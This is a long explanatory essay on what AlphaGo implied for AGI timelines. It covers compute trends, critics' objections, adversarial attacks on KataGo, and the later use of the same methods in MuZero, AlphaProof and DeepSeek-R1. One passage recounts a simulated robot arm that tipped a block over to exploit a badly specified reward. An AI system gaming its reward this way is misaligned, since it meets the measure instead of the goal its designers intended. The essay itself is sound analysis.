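He also compared the trend with the computation needed to simulate a human brain. Published estimates varied enormously, with a median of $10^{18}$ operations a second. At that rate, simulating 18 years of childhood would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach in about 3.5 years. That much computation might be enough for an AI to match an 18-year-old if it learned as efficiently as a brain and had similar data and built-in knowledge. On the lowest estimate, AlphaGo Zero had already used enough computation to simulate those 18 years.

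AI systems learn more slowly than people, so Carey based a second milestone on AlphaGo Zero's training. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman. At an hour per game, a person would need nearly 300 years of continuous play to complete them. Simulating a brain for that long needs about 16 times as much computation as simulating one through childhood, a level the trend would reach in another 14 months. A third milestone, simulating the evolution of the brain, was so far beyond the trend that Carey expected it to take many decades.

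Carey could not tell whether the 300-year milestone was too high or too low for AGI. It might be too low because general intelligence should take more examples to learn than one board game. But it might be too high because AlphaGo Zero started without any knowledge, and he noted that the original AlphaGo had learned from about a tenth as many games. That comparison leaves out the original AlphaGo's self-play games.

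Carey also suggested a simpler test. If you think AGI is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet, you should expect AGI to be more than six years away.

### What happened to the trend

The trend OpenAI described ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a run with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3. That run would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, far below Carey's spending limit for a technology company. GPT-3 may have cost $5–12 million.

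Brockman told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that the growth in compute should continue for five years on existing hardware. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero's level, the largest training run would have reached about $9 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 used an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of that.

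In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They proposed, without much confidence, that AlphaGo had started a separate trend of very large projects at big companies, in which compute doubled about every ten months. Among record-setting systems after 2015, exponential growth at a constant rate explained 66% of the variation in compute with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and 93% without them.

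The research group Epoch AI now treats both programs as outliers when it looks for changes in the trend. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers systems up to May 2024, says that these game-playing systems spent most of their compute on simulated games and "single-handedly warp the trend". Over the whole period from 2010, compute in the ten largest runs grew about 5.3 times a year, and leaving the two programs out makes almost no difference. After about 2018, it grew 4.2 times a year without them and 3.3 times a year with them. Growth slowed in both cases, so the slowdown is not just an effect of AlphaGo Zero's size.

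Epoch AI offered a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could quickly scale them up by using more of it. Beyond about $10^{22}$ FLOP, researchers needed large dedicated clusters, which take time to build.

Training compute has kept growing since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth for leading language models since 2020 at five times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. That is a smaller factor than the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

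Training Grok 4 took almost as much computation as Carey's median estimate for simulating a childhood, an amount the old trend would have reached in about 2022. Grok 4 could not do everything an 18-year-old can, so either its algorithms learned less efficiently than a brain or Carey's median was too low. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, it would reach the 300-year milestone in about 2027.

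### Did the slowdown come when predicted?

The slowdown came earlier than Carey's limits implied, and limits on spending did not cause it. He was not wrong, because he had presented his figures as upper bounds. Companies have since shown that they will spend more than he assumed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That covers everything the company does, including serving customers, so it can't be compared directly with Carey's $20 billion for a single run.

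Carey's larger limit may still apply eventually. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* forecast that the most expensive run would pass $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062. The forecast started from $380 million in 2025 and assumed that costs would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Epoch AI's recent figure is a factor of 3.5 a year, which would take the cost past $233 billion in about 2030.

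Other limits may slow the growth of training compute sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Once they have most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Companies have also been training each model for longer, and Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their longest economical length, about nine months, around 2027.

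Garfinkel was right that compute could not keep growing at its 2018 pace. He also expected AI progress to slow soon and disappoint people unless something major changed, but the slowdown has not happened. On Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But compute was still growing fivefold each year, so his prediction about what happens when spending reaches its limit remains untested.

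Extending OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero would have predicted about 27 more doublings in training compute by the release of Grok 4. There were between 11 and 12. The traditional two-year doubling would have predicted about four, which is too low but closer to the actual number.

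## Does mastering a board game say anything about general intelligence?

Mastering Go is evidence about general intelligence, but only about the abilities that Go requires. AlphaGo is good evidence that neural networks can learn to make some of the judgements that people make by intuition. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so without a perfect simulator and a clear winner, or that one system can learn many unrelated skills. Critics raised several objections along these lines, and some weaken the case for shorter timelines much more than others.

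### What makes Go easy for a machine

Several features of Go make it unusually easy for a program to learn, even though it is hard for people. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that "Games are a very, very unusual thing." He was not sure that the ideas in AlphaZero would generalize readily.

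Both Go players can see the whole board, so a program only has to search forward from the current position. A doctor diagnosing a patient can't see most of what is happening inside the body, and a business negotiator doesn't know the other side's lowest price. But hidden information alone has not been much of a barrier. In January 2017, nine months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program called Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professional poker players after 20 days of play. In 2018, Quanta Magazine described StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only the areas around their own forces, as still beyond AI. A DeepMind program reached grandmaster, the game's top rank, the following year.

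Go also has an unambiguous goal. AlphaZero received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, which matched what its programmers cared about. A self-driving car should arrive promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life when something unexpected happens, and it is hard to turn these aims into a number. Programs that learn by trial and error exploit mistakes in that number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to tip the block over instead of picking it up.

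The most important feature is probably the simulator. The rules of Go determine exactly what follows from every move, so a computer can generate as much realistic practice as it has time for. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the famous game results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Simulations of a robot arm include basic physics but miss the details of how surfaces touch, so a robot has to practise on real bottles to learn to screw on a cap. If each attempt took ten seconds, a single robot would need

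$$\frac{4{,}900{,}000 \times 10}{86{,}400} \approx 567 \text{ days}$$

to make as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days.

A simulator also lets a program take moves back. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, returning to the real position after each one. A surgeon can't undo an incision to try another. The search must also count how often it has tried each move, which is simple when there are at most 362. The force a robot arm applies at each joint varies continuously, so its possible moves can't be listed and counted in the same way.

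Finally, self-play always provides an opponent of the right strength. When the program learns a new tactic, its opponent learns it too, so the program has to learn to counter it. Many important tasks, such as finding a treatment for a disease, have no opponent that improves as the learner does.

Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, listed several of these features among those that make a problem suitable for reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. He thought none was strictly necessary, but that a problem with more of them was definitely easier. Go has nearly all of them. When people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

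Because of these features, even if Go is about as hard for people as surgery, it doesn't follow that the method that mastered Go will soon master surgery. Stein (2018) made this point in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*. He asked whether AlphaZero meant that AGI would soon be a solved problem and answered "Hardly", because playing chess is so different from what a robot has to do in the real world.

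But Go already had all of these features in 1997, when Deep Blue won at chess, and Go programs stayed weak for years afterwards. The features explain why computers mastered Go before less convenient tasks that also require intuition, but not why it happened in 2016. Apart from faster hardware, the main change by then was that neural networks could learn to judge positions, which was the part of the result that Yudkowsky and MIRI cared about. The objection therefore considerably weakens the argument for shorter timelines but doesn't defeat it.

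### Nielsen on intuition

*Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, by the computer scientist Michael Nielsen, made the best early case that AlphaGo mattered beyond Go. Writing shortly after the Lee Sedol match, Nielsen first rejected the usual reasons for being impressed, such as the number of possible positions in Go or the forecasts that a computer win was ten years away. He asked whether the technical advance would be useful elsewhere, as Deep Blue's had not been.

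Deep Blue scored positions by combining more than 8,000 factors. One was a penalty for having a pawn in front of its own rook, since the pawn normally makes the rook less valuable. Deep Blue reduced the penalty if the pawn could get out of the way by capturing something, a detail its developers said was crucial in one of the games against Kasparov. Go players talk instead about whether a position has "good shape", which nobody had managed to turn into a formula after decades of trying. AlphaGo acquired a very similar sense of shape from examples and practice, through billions of tiny adjustments to its network.

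Nielsen considered AlphaGo the leading edge of a broader development, not a revolutionary breakthrough in itself. Neural networks had also learned to play 49 Atari games and could redraw a photograph in the style of van Gogh. The van Gogh example supports his case because painting has no winner, opponent or simulator, so the evidence that networks can capture intuition did not come only from tasks as convenient as Go.

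He also warned against concluding that AGI was near just because computers, which were already good at logic, now seemed capable of intuition too. People use the word "intuition" for many different mental activities, and a network that is good at one may be useless at another. Nielsen ended by asking whether computers might soon capture the judgement needed to write mathematical proofs or stories. AI models now write both, so the kind of intuition Go requires was less of a special case than a sceptic might have expected in 2016.

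### How much did DeepMind build in?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote an agent's abilities as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for the algorithms it starts with, $r$ for its built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for its built-in knowledge and $e$ for its experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and only a minimal $a$, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

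AlphaGo Zero had much more than that. Its programmers gave it the rules of Go, the symmetries of the board, and a tree search, so it never had to learn how to look ahead. They also used convolutional networks, which automatically recognize a pattern wherever it appears on the board. The software engineer's analysis *AlphaGo Zero* also named the success of these networks as one of two things special to Go that made the method viable. Marcus added that most of the 17 people behind the program knew Go well, including Fan Hui.

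He contrasted this with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no rules, no tree search and no representation of any particular game beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. He suspected that DeepMind had tried this program on Go, found that it failed, and not reported the result. This was only a guess, based on how easy the test would have been.

AlphaGo Zero's built-in search and its learned judgement both contributed a great deal to its strength. Without the tree search, its rating fell by more than 2,100 Elo points. But the network alone was still rated close to the full AlphaGo system that beat Fan Hui, so by the end of training it could play at about professional level without looking ahead.

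Marcus concluded that different tasks will need different built-in machinery, such as tree search for board games, ways of handling grammar for language, and an understanding of other minds for a game of alliances like Diplomacy. He expected that even a system that could play both Atari and board games would need more machinery than either of DeepMind's programs had. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, is a direct test of this because it used one algorithm for Atari, Go, chess and shogi. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the rules to look ahead. It kept the tree search, as Marcus would have expected, but needed less knowledge of each game than AlphaZero.

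At a debate in October 2017, Marcus listed ten things that AI might need from the start, including objects, causality and a way to weigh costs against benefits. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and had developed convolutional networks, replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Large language models have since learned from text to reason about many of them, without programmers building them in, which favours LeCun's view.

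The objection weakens DeepMind's description of its program more than it weakens the argument about timelines. MIRI argued that existing techniques had been enough to beat the best humans at Go. Tree search and convolutional networks were both existing techniques, and MIRI's argument doesn't depend on whether the program learned them or its programmers supplied them. Marcus's view would lengthen timelines if each new kind of task needed machinery that nobody had invented yet, but AlphaGo is no evidence of that.

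### One method for three games

Another doubt was whether DeepMind's method would work even for other board games. A few days into the Lee Sedol match, LeCun recommended *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, a post by John Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft. Langford pointed out that Monte Carlo tree search was known to be unusually effective in Go, so he found it unclear whether AlphaGo's algorithm would extend to games where that search works less well.

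AlphaZero settled this in December 2017 by beating the champion programs in chess and shogi without using random playouts, the part of the search that Langford's doubt was about.

Netimperative (2016) reported that after AlphaGo's third win of the match, LeCun congratulated the team and asked whether it could do the same purely by reinforcement learning, without first training on games between humans. AlphaGo Zero did so 19 months later.

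People who set a test for a method should be somewhat more impressed when the method passes, and these two results make AlphaGo look less like a trick that only works in Go. But they still cover a small part of what people do. Marcus noted that AlphaZero's three games are all two-player games with complete information, no luck and a fixed set of moves, in which one player's win is the other's loss. Success in them is good evidence about a fourth such game, but much weaker evidence about charades, which takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

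### General methods and general systems

Brundage wrote in February 2016 that researchers had been showing general approaches for building narrow systems, and that this progress need not bring general approaches for building general systems any closer. Building general systems requires, among other things, *transfer learning*, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do another. He thought transfer learning had not yet had a success comparable to the Atari results or AlphaGo.

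AlphaZero is a clear case of what Brundage described. DeepMind could use it for three games, but training it on chess did not improve its play at Go. Marcus listed things that any human Go player can do and AlphaGo Zero could not, such as saying whether the position is symmetrical or which colour has more stones on the board, losing on purpose, and playing on a board of another size.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) explained why people overlook this. When someone does one thing well, we assume they can do related things too, and we're usually right. If a stranger gives you clear directions in your own language, you might also ask them how to pay on the local bus. Brooks called this generalizing from performance to competence, and argued that it fails for machines. A program of the time could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but could not work out how far a person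 can throw a Frisbee or whether one is edible. AlphaGo and Deep Blue likewise could not adapt to a small change in the rules of their games, as a good human player can.

Brooks published the same argument before AlphaGo existed, so he was not just making excuses for Go after the fact. Brooks (2015) warned in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* that words like "think" and "intelligence" combine many different meanings. The argument has remained popular. The blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) included it among four of Brooks's points that he considered particularly relevant to the current excitement about AI.

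Later systems have closed some of the gaps on these lists. Wu trained a single KataGo network on boards of many sizes and under several versions of the rules, though KataGo practised these variations beforehand, whereas a person can adapt to a new one on the spot. Current AI models that accept images can answer all of Brooks's questions about Frisbees. He also wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. AI models now do this easily. Brooks was right about what AlphaGo lacked, but AlphaGo's limits were a poor guide to how soon later systems would overcome them.

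François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher then at Google, went further and argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure. He told Quanta Magazine that people should not overestimate the importance of these results, because "Humans are not very good at games." In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher if it can handle situations very different from its training, and lower the more knowledge and experience it needed to do so.

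By this standard, AlphaGo Zero was less intelligent than a human professional, who needs far fewer games to become strong. Programs that learned to play Atari games had the same weakness. Irpan calculated that one of the best in 2017 needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to reach human level on the typical game, while most people pick up an Atari game within minutes.

Chollet's definition is more useful for comparing minds than for forecasting, because AGI, in the sense of matching people across most intellectual tasks, depends on what a system can eventually do. When practice is plentiful, inefficient learning only makes training more expensive, but it can prevent a system from learning a task at all when practice is scarce, as in surgery. His point therefore matters most for tasks that lack Go's other conveniences.

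### LeCun's cake

LeCun's best-known comment on AlphaGo answered a post on the technology site Slashdot, which had declared that "true AI" needed no more big breakthroughs. Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief* quoted his reply that this was "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong". He compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. He said researchers could make the icing and the cherry but did not know how to make the cake, and there might be other obstacles that nobody had noticed yet.

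His reason had to do with information. The more a system has to predict, the more it can learn from each example, and a reward is very little to predict. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which is at most one bit. The results of all 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run therefore come to at most

$$\frac{4{,}900{,}000}{8} \approx 610{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or roughly the size of one novel saved as plain text. A single short video contains far more than that.

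AlphaGo Zero got around the shortage with its tree search, which gave the network a better list of move probabilities to imitate at every turn. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point when introducing an interview with the AI researcher Eric Jang. A language model that learns from rewards, by contrast, may have to work out which of more than 100,000 pieces of text led to the right answer. Patel called AlphaGo "still the cleanest worked example" of search, self-play and learning from experience, and thought it could show how more general systems might learn. But AlphaGo could search this way because it had a perfect simulator, so its solution to LeCun's problem is hard to use elsewhere.

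By 2019, LeCun preferred the term *self-supervised learning*, in which a system hides part of its data and learns to predict the missing part. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) quoted his prediction that this method, with massive data and very large networks, would bring the next revolution in AI. The article's examples included two 2018 language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. Researchers who favoured reinforcement learning answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. They argued that a program can get many more rewards from its experience, for instance by treating whatever it achieved as if that had been the goal.

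LeCun was largely right about how to build general systems. Companies now build their most general systems by training very large networks to predict text, then adding reinforcement learning. The text prediction is more important, but AlphaGo was not trained to do it, and nobody could have learned how to train a network that way by studying Go.

Yet his objection gave little reason to expect long timelines, because knowing that a breakthrough is missing barely helps predict how long it will take to find. OpenAI released its first GPT model 27 months after LeCun said that nobody knew how to make the cake. He doesn't think language models will be enough for human-level AI, but they removed much of the obstacle he had described. His objection does refute the claim on Slashdot that no breakthroughs remained, but it is compatible with MIRI's weaker claim that fewer remained than its staff used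 to think.

### No signs of a revolution

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied AI for the Department of Defense. Its report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), found that AI was in the middle of a revolution, but with "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". JASON described Go as a game that people had long thought to require something like general intelligence, and classed AlphaGo as a hybrid of deep learning and conventional search.

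MIRI reported the finding in its newsletter in early 2017, in the same list as AlphaGo's 60 straight wins over top professionals. Its staff therefore knew of the finding when they announced shorter timelines that April. MIRI also quoted JASON's remark that claims of an existential threat from AI "seem at best uninformed", but left out the start of the sentence, in which JASON attributed that opinion to most computer scientists.

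JASON's definition of AGI required machines to sustain long-term goals and intentions of their own, in addition to performing any intellectual task that a person can. Today's models could become very capable at such tasks before they can sustain goals and intentions of their own. JASON also expected that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly", which was a mistake, since deep neural networks are the core of every leading general-purpose AI model.

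JASON also observed that the boundary between existing AI and AGI keeps moving as AI succeeds. This is a problem for sceptics as well as enthusiasts, because if a machine's success at a task convinces people that the task never needed general intelligence, no achievement can count as a sign of AGI. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this by choosing Go as a sign beforehand, though only in private.

### Does narrowness matter for timelines?

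Yudkowsky and MIRI thought AlphaGo's success reduced the number of discoveries still needed for AGI. They had not claimed that AlphaGo was general, so showing that it was narrow does not refute them. But it can make their conclusion much less important, depending on what you think is holding AGI back.

For example, suppose AGI needs two things, human-like intuition and the ability to transfer learning between tasks, and researchers work on both at once. You expect intuition to take 20 more years and transfer to take 30, so you expect AGI in 30 years. AlphaGo then convinces you that intuition will take only 5. You should still expect AGI in

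$$\max(5, 30) = 30 \text{ years}$$

If you had started with estimates of 30 years for intuition and 20 for transfer, the same news would have shortened your AGI estimate from 30 years to 20.

AlphaGo was narrow, so its success gave no reason to expect AGI sooner to people who were already sure that transfer was the bottleneck. Most people were less certain, and for them the narrowness only weakens the case for shorter timelines. People who doubted in 2016 that AlphaGo meant much for AGI often had its narrowness in mind, and Hanson's view that AGI needs a vast number of separate tools leads to a similar conclusion.

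### How a weak player can beat KataGo

In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* revealed a different kind of problem, a weakness in the playing strength that had been taken for granted. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed fixed, and the attacker could use a copy of it to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

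Their first successful attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. Go players objected that a human referee would have given KataGo the win. The team then found an attack that works under any rules. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo responds too late and loses the whole ring.

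This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo far stronger than any human. Looking further ahead helped KataGo only a little, and it still lost 72% of 50 games when it ran 10 million simulations a move. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Without further training, the attacker also won a small share of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so KataGo is not the only program with this weakness.

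People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

The weakness has been difficult to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences. Each protected at least partly against the original attack, so the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program.

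| Defence | Win rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo and the attacker against each other in turn | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Even the program with a different type of network had the same weakness, so convolutional networks can't fully explain it.

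Self-play probably contributes to this failure, because KataGo learned from games against itself, in which it rarely builds such rings. Irpan described a similar failure in 2018, in an experiment where pairs of agents learned laser tag by playing against each other. The agents did well against their training partners but much worse against agents from other training runs, even though the runs differed only in their random starting numbers.

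Image recognition networks had shown the same weakness earlier, and Nielsen cited it in 2016 as a reason for caution about AlphaGo. JASON gave the example of a network that identified a panda in a photograph with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added a pattern invisible to people, the network identified the panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

These results count against Yudkowsky's inference from AlphaGo's moves to human intuition. A competent human player can see that the ring is in trouble. KataGo's evaluations agree with good human judgement in ordinary positions, but KataGo must reach them differently, since it fails where a person would not. AlphaGo was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in 2016 that the brain's way of learning is easy to reproduce.

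The weakness does less damage to the broader case for shorter timelines. Professionals trained with KataGo for years without stumbling on it, and a system with rare blind spots could still do most intellectual work as well as people. Blind spots matter more in jobs where someone is looking for them, such as detecting fraud, and AI may take longer to match people there. It's also hard to compare KataGo fairly with humans, because nobody could play millions of games against a frozen copy of Lee Sedol to search for his weaknesses.

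## Did the methods behind the Go programs work outside games?

The methods worked in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, but researchers had to change or drop parts of them each time. No system became general by practising from a random start, which is how AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Companies first trained today's general models on enormous amounts of human writing, then improved them by trial and error. Sceptics had expected the methods not to spread because they relied on Go's conveniences, such as its known rules and clear winner, but some of these mattered much more than others.

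### MuZero had to learn the rules

AlphaZero used the rules of a game to work out which position would follow from each move. DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, described, has to learn this. It consists of three functions that DeepMind trained together:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

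The first, $h$, turns what the program has observed so far, such as Atari screens, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second, $g$, takes a hidden state and a possible move $a$ and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored, $r$. The third, $f$, suggests moves and estimates the result, as AlphaGo Zero's network did. Tree search then explores hidden states instead of real positions.

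The program is trained only to predict moves, results and points accurately, so its hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board and can leave out any detail that affects none of them.

MuZero became slightly stronger at Go than AlphaZero, while using less computation per position. On 57 Atari games, it set a record, with a median score about 20 times that of a human tester. Even a program that looks ahead could therefore play well without programmers supplying the rules.

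But MuZero still needed a lot of practice on the real game. The record scores took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to learn from less play scored about seven times the human level after 200 million frames, or 39 days. A robot can't practise that much on real bottles. Looking ahead also helped much less in Atari than in Go, and running more than about 100 simulations per move in Atari added nothing. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that MuZero's predictions may have been less accurate in Atari. They left games with chance to future work, and their method did not directly address hidden information, as in poker.

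Outside games, the gains were modest. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) credits MuZero's approach with about 4% better video compression at YouTube and about 4% better use of memory on chips. Versions adapted to a single problem, such as laying out chips or sorting data, brought improvements of 5–30%. Improvements of this size can be worth a lot of money to Google, but they are much smaller than the jump in Go.

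### AlphaProof: a proof checker in place of a winner

Mathematics is a better test of whether the method works outside games, because it is open-ended and people value it for its own sake. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program inspired by AlphaZero that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At each point in a proof, a network suggests next steps and estimates how promising the proof looks, and tree search explores the suggestions. A proof that Lean accepts counts as a win, and training makes the network more likely to suggest the steps that led to it.

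A slightly bad move in Go rarely loses the game immediately, but a bad step in a proof can leave the program trying to prove something false. A proof step can also split a problem into several parts, and the program must prove all of them.

Mathematics also has no opponent that improves along with the program. DeepMind made up for this with a huge supply of exercises. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems written by people, from school level to olympiad level, into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal statements. For the hardest problems, the program generated variants and trained on those before trying the original again, with easier variants serving much the same purpose as weaker opponents.

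At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they reached a silver-medal score, the first medal-level result by an AI system. They needed several days of computation, while the contestants had nine hours. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers reported limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

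Later provers have gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for North American undergraduates. Harmonic's Aristotle, which still uses Monte Carlo tree search, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also written formal solutions to open problems posed by mathematician Paul Erdős.

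AlphaProof is the clearest success for the Go method outside games. But DeepMind first trained it on human code, mathematics and proofs, and the exercises it then practised on by itself also came from people.

### Language models that practise on checkable answers

A language model can practise in a similar way on ordinary questions, as long as somebody already knows the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with a model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the method in detail. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A simple program checks whether each final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or runs the model's code on test cases. Each answer $i$ then gets a score that compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

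$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for the correct format, which this example leaves out.)

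During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Without being shown how to reason, it learned to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. The run took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, which happens to be close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

DeepSeek's method uses no tree search or value network, so it has more in common with the self-play stage of the original AlphaGo, which made every move in a won game more likely, than with AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek tried tree search, citing AlphaGo as the inspiration, but gave it up. A language model has vastly more possible continuations than a Go player, and when DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. DeepSeek also found it very hard to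 train a network to judge a half-finished answer, as AlphaGo's value network judged a half-finished game.

DeepSeek warned that its failures with tree search did not prove the method unworkable, and other researchers soon used it in training again. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a search that adds text in pieces of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An answer of up to 16,384 tokens therefore takes at most 64 steps, fewer than the number of moves in a typical game of Go.

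The table compares the ingredients.

| | AlphaGo Zero | MuZero | AlphaProof | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts without human examples | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Practises against itself | Yes | In board games | No | No |
| Uses tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a network that estimates its prospects | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learns from automatically scored results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

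Only the last ingredient is common to all four, and it is at least as old as TD-Gammon.

### Why starting from nothing worked only in games

Two programs that place stones at random will still finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from in its first game. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, which never solves a mathematics problem. If the model gives 16 answers to a problem and all of them are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them.

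If each answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one right answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^{16}$$

At R1-Zero's starting accuracy of 15.6%, a group of 16 answers has about a 93% chance of containing at least one right answer. If the accuracy were one in 100,000, only about one group in 6,000 would contain one. Actual accuracy varies a lot from problem to problem, but the comparison shows how much a model's starting ability matters.

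R1-Zero got its starting ability from human writing. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. The company wrote that this exposure lets a model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones. When it tried the same reinforcement learning on much smaller models, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

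The order of training was the same as in the original AlphaGo, which imitated human moves before it practised. That program turned out to be a better guide to how companies would build general AI than AlphaGo Zero, which showed that imitation was unnecessary in Go. Many people had taken AlphaGo Zero's result as the more important one. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to be trained in the same order as the original AlphaGo, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards.

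Both sides of the old debate can find support in this history. Hanson had argued that a capable system needs a huge stock of detailed knowledge, and language models did need one. The human skills that Yudkowsky called "crap" made these models broadly useful. Anyone who concluded from AlphaGo Zero that AI could do without human writing was wrong, at least about how the first broad systems would arise.

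Yudkowsky can answer that nobody had to organize that knowledge for the machine. One general method learned law, chemistry, programming and other subjects from raw text, without a separate component for each. He had suggested in 2017 that a better design might do this, whereas Hanson had expected many firms to share special-purpose tools.

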